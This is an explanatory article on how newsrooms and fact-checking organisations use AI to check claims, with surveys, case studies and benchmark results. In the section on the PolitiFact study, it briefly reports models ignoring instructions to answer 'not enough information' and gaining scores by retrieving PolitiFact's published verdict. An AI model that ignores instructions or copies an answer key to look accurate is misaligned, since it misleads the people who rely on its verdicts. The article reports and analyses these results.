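# AI-assisted fact-checking in journalism: how reliable it is and what outlets should disclose

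## What is AI-assisted fact-checking, and how does it work?

In AI-assisted fact-checking, a language model does part of the work of checking factual claims, and a person is responsible for the result. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in response to instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A claim is a statement that evidence can show to be true or false. "Unemployment fell last year" is a claim, while "the government has failed young people" is an opinion until someone says what would count as failing. A verdict is the checker's judgement of a claim, such as true, half true, false or not enough evidence.

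### Two jobs with one name

Journalists use "fact-checking" for two jobs. *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) calls them internal and external fact-checking. In internal fact-checking, an outlet checks its own text before publishing it. In external fact-checking, an outlet publishes an article that judges a claim someone else has made in public. Graves and Amazeen date internal fact-checking to the 1920s, when *Time* and *The New Yorker* set up the first checking departments. External fact-checking grew with the web. FactCheck.org started in 2003 and PolitiFact in 2007, and by February 2018 a yearly census counted 149 such outlets in 53 countries. By then, magazines had been cutting internal fact-checking for two decades, and *Time* and *Newsweek* had both closed their departments in 1996.

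*The New Yorker* kept its fact-checking department, which had thirty people in March 2025. *Trust is a fragile plant* (McIntosh, 2025), by the department's head, explains that writers hand over their sources, and checkers go through the books, emails and documents as well as the original reporting. Unless there is a good reason not to, they also contact every person and organisation in the story. Magazine checkers usually mark every fact in the draft, sometimes down to a single word, and cross each one off after comparing it with its source. *How to work with fact-checkers* (Cross, 2025) gives the view of a journalist who paid for a checker herself. Checkers phone her interviewees to confirm quotes, and they expect recordings, transcripts and documents from her.

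Much of fact-checking is tracing claims back to their original source. For the unemployment rate, the statistics office's release is the primary source, and a newspaper story about it is a secondary source. *Sourcing and Record Keeping*, a training module for checkers, advises finding at least three secondary sources when no primary source exists, and checking that they aren't copies of one wire story. It also advises keeping the marked-up draft and supporting material for at least as long as someone could still sue.

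Few newsrooms can afford all this. Newspapers have mostly relied on reporters and copy editors. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), it is now far more common for reporters to check their own stories alone, with the legal department having the last word.

A published fact-check examines a claim that someone else has made. FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the United States, describes its routine in *Our Process* (last updated December 2025). Staff read transcripts of talk shows, speeches and debates, looking for factual statements that seem wrong or misleading, and ask the speaker for evidence. If the evidence holds up, they drop the claim. If it doesn't, or the speaker provides none, they do their own research in primary sources, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics for employment. PolitiFact's checklist, set out in Holan (2022),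 *PolitiFact’s checklist for thorough fact-checking*, also begins with asking the speaker for evidence. The checker then looks for earlier fact-checks, tries several search wordings, searches specialised databases and consults experts who might disagree with one another. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), an umbrella body, has similar rules for its members. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires them to set out the evidence on both sides, check the key parts of a claim against more than one named source where more than one exists, and link to their evidence so that readers can repeat the work.

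The two jobs overlap because somebody also has to check each fact-check before it is published. At FactCheck.org, a checker goes through each finished article word by word, and usually four people who had no part in the reporting have reviewed it by the time it is published.

### One claim on its way through a system

Suppose a governor says in a speech, "Since I took office we have cut unemployment in half, and it is now the lowest in the country." Three researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington built a system called ClaimCheck that is a good guide to how AI would check this statement. Their paper, *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025), includes the prompts, which are the written instructions the model receives at each step. The researchers adapted these from an earlier system, DEFAME. The model ClaimCheck uses, Qwen3-4B, is small enough to run on a home computer's graphics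 card, where it takes a little over a minute per claim.

**Picking out the claim.** ClaimCheck starts from a claim that a user types in, so a person or a program first has to find that claim in the speech. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a recurring research competition whose tasks follow the steps of journalists' work. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry to the competition, lists the steps in order: detect the claims worth checking, see whether anyone has already checked them, gather evidence, verify, and explain. "Worth checking" usually means that the public cares about the claim and might act on it. By that standard, the governor's sentence on unemployment is worth checking, unlike the thanks to the hosts.

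The governor's statement contains two claims that can be checked separately. One compares the state's unemployment rate now with its rate on the day the governor took office. The other ranks the state against all the others, which requires different figures. Some systems split claims in a separate step, as in the test set-up in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Putta and colleagues only tell the model to consider different aspects of the claim, though Qwen3 often breaks a claim up anyway in the working notes it writes before answering. Splitting takes more time, since every part needs its own search and reading, and the system needs a rule for combining the results. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) counts the whole claim as supported only if every part is.

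**Writing the searches.** The model then receives the claim and writes search queries. The prompt limits it to web searches and instructs it to use as few as necessary, with no repeats. For the governor's claim, the model might search for the state's unemployment rate in the month of the inauguration, the latest rate, and a ranking of all the states.

Retrieval is the step in which a system searches for documents to use as evidence. ClaimCheck sends the queries to Google and gets back web addresses with short extracts. For speed, its public demonstration keeps only the top three results, so the model would not receive an official table that ranked fourth in that search. A FactCheck.org researcher would have gone to the official table first.

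**Reading the evidence.** The model summarizes each article separately in at most five sentences, noting the date and publisher if it can find them. If an article contains nothing relevant, the model prints NONE and the system discards the page. The model then combines the remaining summaries into a short analysis of what supports the claim, what contradicts it, and what is missing. If something is missing, the model can write a new query, and the search and summaries run again. For example, the articles might give the state's rate as 6.2% at the inauguration and 3.1% now but not rank the states, so the model could search for the ranking.

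ClaimCheck gives one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or cherrypicking, and not enough evidence. If the second search turns up two states with lower rates than the governor's, the claim is right about the halving but wrong about the ranking, and none of the four verdicts quite fits. The prompt reserves "conflicting evidence" for reputable sources that contradict each other on the main point, but here every source agrees on the numbers. It reserves "refuted" for claims whose central elements are false. The verdict therefore depends on which half of the sentence the model treats as the main point, whereas under the strict rule for split claims the whole sentence fails. Human checkers have the same trouble. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) explains that PolitiFact looks at the pieces of a compound statement and then rates the whole, on a scale that includes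 "half true".

The fourth label is an abstention, meaning that the evidence does not allow a verdict. System designers disagree about when a model should use it. In ClaimCheck, Putta and colleagues call it a last resort and instruct the model to treat a claim with no credible source as refuted. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, define the equivalent label more widely, as the right answer whenever the evidence is insufficient for any other, and add that it does not imply the claim is false. If the governor had said that three employers privately promised to stay in the state, a web search would probably find nothing. ClaimCheck's rule would then push towards "refuted", while OpenFC's would push towards abstention. ClaimCheck's rule resembles the fact-checkers' convention that the burden of proof lies on the speaker, but FactCheck.org applies that convention after asking the speaker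 for proof, which ClaimCheck cannot do.

Along with its verdict, ClaimCheck's model writes a paragraph explaining why that label applies. The system also keeps a running report of every step, from the queries to the final reasoning, which the user can watch as it is written and download afterwards. Drafting a full article is a newer task, which the CheckThat! competition introduced in 2026. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* describes a system whose model received the professional fact-checkers' verdict and the sources at the outset, then wrote towards that verdict. Its article therefore explains a decision that people made, whereas ClaimCheck's paragraph explains the model's own, and a reader could not tell the two apart by their style.

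Putta and colleagues fixed the order of these steps in advance. Many newer systems are agents, in which the model chooses its next action. In OpenFC, a single model decides at each turn whether to search, open a page, or stop and give a verdict, within a limit of thirty searches and page visits. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) has up to eight rounds and four tools, including two search engines for scholarly papers and a way to run code, which helps with claims that require calculation. It reports its confidence along with its verdict. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) turns the public guidelines of the news agency AFP's fact-checking service into a set of instruction files on topics such as judging a source's credibility, and its agent opens whichever file fits its current step.

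### Where the evidence comes from

ClaimCheck does open-web checking, which means it searches the web and checks a claim against what it finds. Grounded checking is narrower, because the system checks a claim only against a document that someone supplies. *MEDIAREF* (2026) contains a simple example, a prompt that gives the model a text and a claim, tells it to judge "based ONLY on the text", and allows three answers: true, false or not enough evidence. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) applies the same idea to the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. A model compares each claim in a summary with the pages the summary cites, and marks it as clearly supported, contradicted, not mentioned, or ambiguous because the pages disagree.

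Grounded checking compares a claim with supplied source material, much as a magazine checker compares a draft with a folder of sources. It suits questions such as whether a quote matches the transcript or a figure matches the report, but it doesn't test whether the source is right. If an editor supplies the governor's own press release, a grounded check will confirm that unemployment is the lowest in the country, because the press release contains that claim. Somebody has to choose the right document, which for the governor's second claim is a table covering every state. Given only the home state's figures, the system should abstain.

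Researchers often test fact-checking systems on a fixed store of documents for each claim. Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on a store that mixes useful evidence with many irrelevant pages. This imitates a web search, but the documents stay the same from one test to the next.

A system can also check a claim against an archive of earlier fact-checks. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) points out that the same claims come back in new words, so checkers repeat work that has already been done. PolitiFact alone had more than 18,000 fact-checks in 2022. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that compares the first 100 characters of the text a user is viewing with a database of debunked claims. It scores each match and shows those above a threshold with a link to the original article. A second component compares a longer stretch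 of the text with several such collections.

A search of past fact-checks returns a verdict on an older claim, and a person has to decide whether the new claim is the same. Claims about unemployment often aren't, because the rate changes. If a governor repeats last year's sentence, it now refers to this year's rate, and a fact-check that was right last year may now be wrong. *From Articles to Premises* therefore proposes reusing the evidence in old fact-checks as well as their verdicts, and draws on 13,106 PolitiFact articles to do it. Researchers testing open-web systems usually try to exclude such articles. Wang and colleagues block professional fact-checking sites and every page that appeared after the claim, since otherwise the system could copy the answer. A newsroom has no reason to apply these restrictions.

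### What the AI does and what is left to the person

Newsrooms do not have to use AI for every step of fact-checking. They can use it to find sources, to flag doubtful passages or to judge whether claims are true, and the work left for the human fact-checker differs in each case.

When the AI finds sources, it returns documents for the checker to judge. For the governor's claim, that means opening the official table, making sure it covers the right months, and reading off the numbers. The checker must also consider what the search missed. Some evidence sits behind paywalls or in databases that search engines do not reach, and some is known to people but not written down, which is why PolitiFact's checklist ends with the question "What else?" A system that summarises as well as searches also does some of the judging. When ClaimCheck's model prints NONE, it has classed a page as irrelevant,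 and a checker who works only from the summaries will never learn that the page existed.

Flagging is used mostly in pre-publication checking. An editor runs a draft through a model and gets back a list of sentences that may be wrong, perhaps with reasons. A journalist then checks each flagged sentence against its source and corrects it or lets it stand. Unflagged sentences are harder to judge, because the editor can't tell from the draft whether the model compared them with good evidence or had nothing to compare them with. The outlet is responsible for them either way. In published fact-checking, flagging does the job of the staff who comb through transcripts. The system marks sentences worth checking, and a person chooses which to pursue.

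The largest role for AI is to reach a verdict, such as "refuted," and give its reasons, leaving a person to decide whether to adopt them. To decide properly, that person has to follow the links, repeat the comparison and contact the governor's office, which ClaimCheck cannot do because its only action is a web search. At PolitiFact, the writer of a fact-check recommends a rating. An AI verdict could likewise serve as a recommendation to someone with the time and evidence to overrule it. Putta and colleagues seem to have intended something similar, since they label their system experimental and offer the downloadable report to encourage human review.

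### Counting hits and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well any such check separates false claims from true ones. The catch rate is the share of false claims that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that it flags.

Suppose an article contains 100 claims, of which 10 are false and 90 are true, and a tool flags 8 of the false ones and 9 of the true ones. Its catch rate is 80% (8 of 10), and its false-alarm rate is 10% (9 of 90). The editor has 17 flags to check, and more than half of them are mistaken, even though the false-alarm rate sounds low, because the article has many more true claims than false ones. Among the 83 claims without a flag, 2 are false.

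Plain accuracy, the share of all claims that the tool gets right, doesn't show most of this. The tool is right about 8 false claims and 81 true ones out of 100, so its accuracy is 89%. A tool that never flagged anything would score 90% and catch no errors.

How often a tool's flags are correct depends as much on the mix of claims as on the tool. Published fact-checks lean heavily towards falsehoods, partly because outlets such as FactCheck.org drop the claims that turn out to be accurate. Researchers test many of these systems on AVeriTeC, a collection of claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. In the portion that Putta and colleagues used, 61% of the claims are refuted and about 24% supported. If the example above had 90 false claims and 10 true ones instead, the same two rates would give 72 correct flags and one mistaken one. An editor checking the outlet's own copy should expect results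 closer to the original example, because most sentences there are presumably true.

The catch rate and false-alarm rate also depend on how abstentions are counted. Suppose the tool still flags 17 claims, but answers "not enough evidence" for the 2 false claims it had missed and for 10 true claims it had not flagged. If abstentions count as flags, the catch rate rises to 100% and the false-alarm rate to about 21%. Otherwise, they stay at 80% and 10%. Either method is defensible, but a catch rate means little unless the people reporting it say which one they used.

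## Who uses it, and for which tasks?

Most professional fact-checking organisations now use AI in their work. The widest survey is in the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), for which 141 member organisations in 71 countries answered questions in February 2026. Of these, 53.3% had built AI tools into their routine work during 2025, and another 27.7% had tried some without adopting them. Only 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier.

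Research was the most common use, at 77.4% of organisations. That is more than had adopted AI, so the figure must include organisations that were still trying it out. "Research" could mean anything from asking a chatbot for background to running a full search for evidence. Translation followed at 55.5%, then making images, video or audio at 37.2%, and writing or editing at 30.7%. The network did not offer "judging claims" as an answer, so there is no survey figure for how many organisations let a model propose a verdict.

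*The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* links the turn to AI to funding cuts since early 2025, as well as to better tools. In the network's survey, 45.3% of organisations reported lower revenue in 2025 and 38.3% had cut staff. Most organisations (61.7%) have ten or fewer full-time employees. But nearly half named the high cost of AI as an obstacle.

### Finding claims to check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, uses AI mainly to find claims that its staff might want to check. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes the process. Software collects text from newspapers, television, radio, online video, social media and Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament. It splits the text into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. One model tags each article by topic, from a list of 17 that includes health and education.

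A second model sorts the claims by type, such as claims about quantities or about cause and effect. Full Fact built it by training BERT, an older Google language model, on hand-labelled examples. The software drops predictions because nobody can verify them, and the sorting cuts hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Each remaining claim gets a score for how likely it is to be worth a checker's time. Every morning, staff see the highest-scoring claims grouped by topic.

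Full Fact has also begun using newer generative models on long videos. The models pick out passages that make specific health claims, give advice or use emotive language. In one two-hour podcast, a model located the section containing vaccine misinformation, so staff didn't have to listen to the rest. A fact-checker watches each passage before deciding whether to check the claim formally.

People then do the checking. They look for the source of any statistics, offer the speaker a right of reply and write the article, which colleagues review. After publication, the software compares new sentences with claims Full Fact has already checked. If an MP repeats a debunked figure, staff get an alert and can ask for a correction. Early versions of the tool often confused one person or place with another, so Full Fact added a step that compares the names in the two sentences. It has since added a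 generative model, which needs fewer examples to learn from, so it is easier to adapt to other languages.

Full Fact asks its models only questions they can answer from the text alone, such as who is claiming what, or whether two sentences mean the same thing. It wrote in February 2025 that it never asks a model whether a claim is true, because no model at the time could answer reliably. The policy may already be less strict than it sounds. Nyariki (2025), in *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, reported that the system now estimates how much harm a claim could do, based on how believable it is, how likely people are to act on it, and how wrong it is. Estimating how wrong a claim is comes close to giving a verdict, though here it only affects which claims staff see first.

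In this workflow, a person decides what to investigate and does all the work that follows, so a bad score from the software can't by itself produce a false fact-check. It can cause staff to miss a harmful claim, though, because no team can read a third of a million sentences a day. They would find the claim only if they happened to search for it.

More than 40 organisations in about 30 countries use Full Fact's tools, and in late 2025 the charity began offering them to American newsrooms ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Other fact-checkers have built similar systems. Newtral, in Spain, has one tool that looks for factual claims in politicians' posts on X and another that processes speeches. Newtral says these tools have cut the time it spends detecting claims by about 72%.

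### Checking an outlet's own articles

The German magazine *Der Spiegel* has had fact-checkers since the 1950s. Digiday's *Inside Spiegel’s 70-person fact-checking team* describes a department whose staff specialise in subjects such as politics, science or sport, often with doctorates in them. Even so, the department can't check everything that *Der Spiegel* publishes in a day, so it began building an AI tool to do the first pass. The Online News Association's *Case Study* gives the steps:

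1. A fact-checker pastes in the text of an article.
2. A language model extracts the factual statements, including names, dates, places and specific claims.
3. AI agents look for anything that supports or contradicts each statement, both in what the model learned during training and on the web.
4. The tool gives each statement a confidence score and flags those with low scores.
5. Fact-checkers investigate the flagged statements, starting from the sources that the tool supplies.

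The Online News Association describes this as a design, parts of which already worked in the prototype. A search of *Der Spiegel*'s own press database was still only planned. Staff were testing an unfinished (beta) version of the tool, and the publisher was considering a wider rollout. The case study is undated, but it mentions an event on Friday 1 November, which suggests 2024. *Der Spiegel* does not appear to have announced since whether the tool left beta.

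The third step differs from traditional magazine checking because the tool compares the article with the public web and the model's memory instead of the reporter's material. That should work for the date of an election or the spelling of a minister's name, but it can't confirm a quote from an interview only the reporter has heard. Giving the tool the recording might solve that problem, but the publisher must then protect confidential material. The Online News Association lists this among the questions *Der Spiegel* was still working on.

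The scores also determine where the fact-checkers spend their time. An exclusive finding may score low simply because nobody else has reported it, while a mistake copied by many websites may score high. A few useful flags clearly help with articles the department would never have had time to check, but checking only the flagged statements would be less thorough than the word-by-word check a specialist would otherwise have done.

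*Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* (Cuartielles, 2026) reports that staff at Check4Facts, a Greek organisation, complete their usual verification before using a machine-learning tool. The tool then analyses the text and its sources, and sometimes suggests a source that the team had not considered. If it misses something, the organisation is no worse off than before, provided that staff don't check less carefully because they expect the tool to catch their mistakes. However, using the tool last saves no labour.

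### Checking what AI has drafted

Sourcebase News, which launched in October 2026, uses AI to find evidence and to write. Its founders are Glenn Kessler, who rated politicians' claims for *The Washington Post* for about 15 years, and Ron Suskind, a Pulitzer Prize-winning reporter. In *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line*, Kessler (2026) calls their approach "AI on a leash" and describes two kinds of article.

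Investigative reporters use Sourcebase's software to ask questions about very large collections of documents, such as court filings and government records. The software answers with citations, and the reporter opens the cited documents to check whether they support the answer. People choose, report and write the stories. In one of the first, Marilyn W. Thompson used the software to find a little-noticed FBI investigation into threats against Jeffrey Epstein's victims in documents that were already public. Kessler warns that a document's contents may still be false, since even a sworn deposition can contain a lie.

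The second is a daily morning report on what Donald Trump posted on Truth Social after nine the previous evening. AI writes the first draft overnight, using an archive of Trump's statements since 2007 that includes 7,000 videos and 34,000 posts. A human editor then verifies the claims, adds context and decides what to publish. Because the editor starts from a full draft, they must check what it contains and notice what it leaves out. The draft might quote one old statement that contradicts a new post and miss three others that agree with the post. Kessler's article is a launch announcement, so it describes how the founders intend to work and gives no figures on how much the editors change or how many mistakes they find.

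Some outlets have removed the editor's review. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes *Redazione Zero*, an Italian news site where AI agents choose and write the stories. Separate AI verifiers check each article and can block it. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules, including a ban on crime and court reporting. Salmeri does not review or approve articles before they appear, but still accepts responsibility for them. At *RuntimeWire*, an American outlet, the founder Ryan Merket also answers for every story and puts his own name on it. Merket decides in advance which kinds of story the system may publish automatically. At both outlets, a reader could find out who is responsible, but that person may not have read the article before it appeared.

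### What fact-checkers hand over and what they keep

Interviews show more clearly than the survey what limits fact-checkers set on AI. Between May and September 2025, Basak Bozkurt, Mohsen Mosleh and Helen Margetts interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations operating in 41 countries for *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026). They found that practice varied widely. Some interviewees only put questions to a chatbot, while others worked at organisations that had built their own systems, including chatbots that check claims for the public. The interviewees nevertheless described AI as an assistant in work that people lead, and set clear limits on what they would automate. Their complaints included invented facts, unpredictable answers and statements that they couldn't trace to a source.

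A second paper, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), draws on the same interviews, so the two count as one piece of evidence about fact-checkers' views. It covers Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write for posts on X and that appear only if users who usually disagree with one another rate them as helpful. In June 2025, X announced that AI could write notes too. The interviewees saw some value in this, saying AI could draft notes, find earlier fact-checks and combine several people's contributions, much as they already used it for transcribing, summarising and gathering evidence. They objected to letting it publish notes without human oversight, and one said that "AI alone should not decide what is true or false."

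Bozkurt and colleagues also propose a system in which AI first classifies each claim, then sends simple ones to volunteers and complex or risky ones to professionals. This sorting is an editorial decision too, because a dangerous claim that the AI classes as simple may never reach a professional unless a volunteer passes it on.

Cuartielles interviewed 20 people at 19 organisations in France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece between May and July 2024. All the organisations used AI, or had used it, most often for monitoring and gathering possible falsehoods. The second most common use was production, such as transcribing, translating and summarising. Seven organisations had developed their own tools. Newtral and VerificaRTVE, the fact-checking service of Spain's public broadcaster, said they used AI only for gathering and monitoring, and their staff established what was false.

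FactReview, in Greece, used three chatbots to collect and summarise background before a check began. Its director, Andronikos Koutroumpelis, called them "backstage assistants". Fact-checkers at the Portuguese newspaper *Público* sometimes asked a chatbot to shorten a headline. All the organisations told Cuartielles that people should keep full control. Some also feared that relying too much on AI would make fact-checkers lazy.

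Fengler (2026), in *Fact-checking*, reports on a conference panel in Dortmund where Regina Cazzamatta of LUT University in Finland spoke, and describes a project that appears to be hers. The researchers interviewed fact-checkers, though Fengler doesn't give their number or countries, and found that their answers largely agreed with the written guidelines of 18 organisations. Fact-checkers used AI in monitoring, research, production and distribution, but insisted that a person must be responsible for everything they publish. Many of the guidelines prohibit automated production of content. This is compatible with the finding that 30.7% of organisations in the network's survey use AI for writing or editing, if most of them use it the way *Público* does.

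Across the studies, fact-checkers use AI for transcription, translation, monitoring, summaries and searches for earlier fact-checks, but they decide the verdict themselves and remain responsible for the published text. This division is less clear in practice, because an AI summary also determines which parts of a document the checker sees.

What people say about their work in interviews may also differ from how the whole office works. At Ellinika Hoaxes in Greece and Les Surligneurs in France, individual fact-checkers were experimenting with AI by trial and error, without a common routine. All these interviews took place at least a year before the newest models appeared.

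### Overnight batches

Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, thinks this division is about to change. In November 2026, he collected 82 photos circulating on X and had an AI agent check them overnight, unsupervised. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) calls the results brilliant and reproduces several of them unedited.

One photo supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy, although that version was not released in North America until June 2005. It concluded that the scene was fabricated. For another photo, of the actor John Cena in a red dress, the agent found the original picture from a 2023 film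 set, in which Cena wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt.

Caulfield says the agent's output still needs human validation. The agent couldn't read SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google and its partners put in AI-generated images, so Caulfield added that test by hand to a couple of the checks, in about thirty seconds. But the agent saved hours, and Caulfield forecasts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that handles claims in batches. Caulfield expects the profession to survive and even thrive, with fact-checkers reviewing finished checks instead of starting from scratch.

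In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 73% of respondents expected AI to play a supporting role in their work over the next three years. Only 5.8% expected it to take the lead, down from 12.9% a year earlier. About a third of the organisations had only tested AI tools or had not used them at all. Respondents also named cost, ethical concerns and other obstacles that a better model would not necessarily remove. A forecast about every fact-checker in the world by mid-2027 is therefore probably too strong.

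Caulfield's evidence also has limits. It comes from one run, which the tool's own builder judged, and Caulfield doesn't say how many of the 82 checks were wrong. Many of the checks relied on older fact-checks, which somebody had to research. Claims about photos may also suit an agent better than other claims, because the evidence is often an earlier copy of the photo online, whereas checking a politician's account of a private meeting usually means phoning the people who were there.

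The fact-checkers' evidence is dated in a different way. They answered before Caulfield's run, and some of their objections, such as invented sources, may weaken as models improve. But their insistence that a person should be responsible for the verdict doesn't depend on how good the models are. Caulfield doesn't dispute it, since people would still validate the results.

Full Fact and Caulfield differ on when a person gets involved. At Full Fact, a person chooses the claim and studies the evidence before anyone has reached a conclusion. In Caulfield's process, the person receives a conclusion with the evidence attached and has to decide how much of the work to repeat. The check of the Bieber photo links to five sources. If a fact-checker spent ten minutes on each photo, opening the links and repeating the comparisons, 82 photos would take nearly 14 hours. At two minutes each, they would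 take less than three hours, but the fact-checker would have time to do little more than read the agent's explanation and open a link or two.

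## How often does AI judge claims correctly?

In tests published since late 2025, language models have matched professional fact-checkers' verdicts on between a fifth and more than nine-tenths of claims. Much of that range comes from differences in test design, since some tests gave the model the answer and others gave it nothing to read. Many tests also used models that their makers have since replaced.

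### Accuracy and macro F1

Researchers usually compare a system's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The simplest measure is accuracy, but a tool that never flags anything can still score 90%, as in the first section's example. Macro F1 guards against this by scoring each type of verdict separately and averaging the results.

Suppose a test has ten claims, eight false and two true. System A calls every claim false. System B calls six of the false claims false and the other four claims true. Both are 80% accurate, but System A is useless because it would give the same answer to any claim.

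The F1 score for a verdict combines precision and recall. For the verdict "false", for example, precision is the share of claims the AI labels false that are actually false, and recall is the catch rate, the share of false claims that it labels false. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

For "false", System A has a precision of 8/10 and a recall of 8/8, which gives an F1 of 0.89. It never uses "true", so its F1 for that label is 0, and its macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.44. System B has a precision of 6/6 and a recall of 6/8 for "false" (F1 0.86), and a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/2 for "true" (F1 0.67). Its macro F1 is 0.76.

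Macro F1 gives every type of verdict equal weight, however rare it is, so a system that can't recognise "conflicting evidence" loses as much as one that can't recognise "false". A macro F1 of 0.76 therefore doesn't mean a system is right 76% of the time.

### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's ratings

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, November 2025) shows most clearly how much accuracy depends on what the model can read. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims from PolitiFact's archive, spanning 2007 to October 2024. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, and had to pick which of six ratings PolitiFact gave it: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, or "pants on fire", which means false and ridiculous. It could also answer "not enough information",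 which never matches a PolitiFact rating.

The models first answered from memory. Those with a built-in web search then answered with it switched on. Finally, every model answered with summaries of PolitiFact's own articles in front of it. These are the macro F1 scores for six of the models, with six summaries per claim in the archive tests:

| Model | From memory | Web search | Archive | Web search and archive |
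|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | no search | 0.89 | no search |
| o1 | 0.38 | no search | 0.91 | no search |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | no search | 0.38 | no search |

Answering from memory, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's rating on 27% of the claims, while answering "false" every time would have matched 31%. Reasoning models, which write out notes before they answer, scored only 0.06 higher on average, and one of Google's scored lower than its standard version.

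Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal, raising GPT-4o's score by 0.50. Google's models did worse with it, probably because they hardly used what they found. Gemini 2.0 Flash linked to a web page in 14 of its 6,137 answers. GPT-4o linked to at least one page in 64% of its answers, and in 46% it linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. Some of its gain must therefore have come from finding the published answer.

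To build the archive, DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older model, summarise each of 24,451 PolitiFact articles in one paragraph. For every tested claim, a search program fetched the most similar summaries. When it fetched six, the right one was among them 98% of the time and usually ranked first. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model being tested only had to recognise which summary matched the claim and copy the rating.

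An F1 of 0.90 in these conditions shows that models can match a claim to an existing fact-check. This is useful because politicians repeat themselves, but it is little evidence that a model can verify a new claim. DeVerna and colleagues conclude more broadly that models lack access to the right information more than the ability to reason over it. The archive test can't support this conclusion, because a model can copy a verdict with little reasoning. A better test would have kept the evidence in the summaries and deleted the verdicts.

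Some models struggled even to copy from the summaries they were given. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 0.38 on this task. The best combination, GPT-4o with both web search and the archive, gave the "pants on fire" rating to only 64% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated that way. When none of the summaries was relevant, the models often gave a rating anyway, despite instructions to answer "not enough information."

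DeVerna and colleagues also found that OpenAI's search models cited PolitiFact most often, with FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN also prominent. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the research for general readers from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that nearly 99% of the sources counted as generally credible on the scale of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

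The sources also leaned left, even without PolitiFact. This finding is based on who shared links to each site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, so it describes a site's audience, not the accuracy of its articles. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the skew comes from the models, the search engines behind them, or the audiences of reliable outlets.

The newest models in this study date from March 2025 and are now several generations old. Current models probably search better than GPT-4o did, so 0.76 is a poor estimate of how well a chatbot with web search performs at the end of 2026.

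### Checking against a supplied document

The most recent scores are for grounded checking and come from LLM-AggreFact's public ranking, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Its test has 29,320 statements from 11 collections, and people have labelled each one as supported or unsupported. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of supported statements that a system accepts and the percentage of unsupported statements that it catches. A system that accepted everything would score 50%.

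*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes the system that had the top score in mid-November 2026, 79.5%. Five systems that companies released earlier in 2026 scored between 78.5% and 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson put the margin of error on their own score at about one point either way, so the ranking among these systems means very little.

GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of the supported statements and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. Suppose an editor ran it on an article with 100 claims, 10 of which the reporter's notes don't support. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 16 of the other 90, so about two out of three flags would be mistaken.

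One of the 11 collections resembles newsroom work more than the rest. It pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, and a typical unsupported summary gets only one detail wrong. Of its 558 summaries, 57 are unsupported. GauntletScore had the leaderboard's best result on this collection but caught only 33 of the 57. The mistakes it caught included a wrong time, a wrong quantity and two sides swapped. The true detection rate could be quite different because the sample of unsupported summaries is so small, but an outlet that uses AI to summarise its own articles shouldn't assume that a second AI will find most of the errors.

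GauntletScore uses three commercial models to check whether a document supports a statement. Two fast models read every statement, and a slower general-purpose model also reads it unless both are confident that the document supports it. Both were confident on a fifth of statements, and the verdict was right for 98.7% of these, with 74 mistakes. An outlet could reasonably check such statements less thoroughly.

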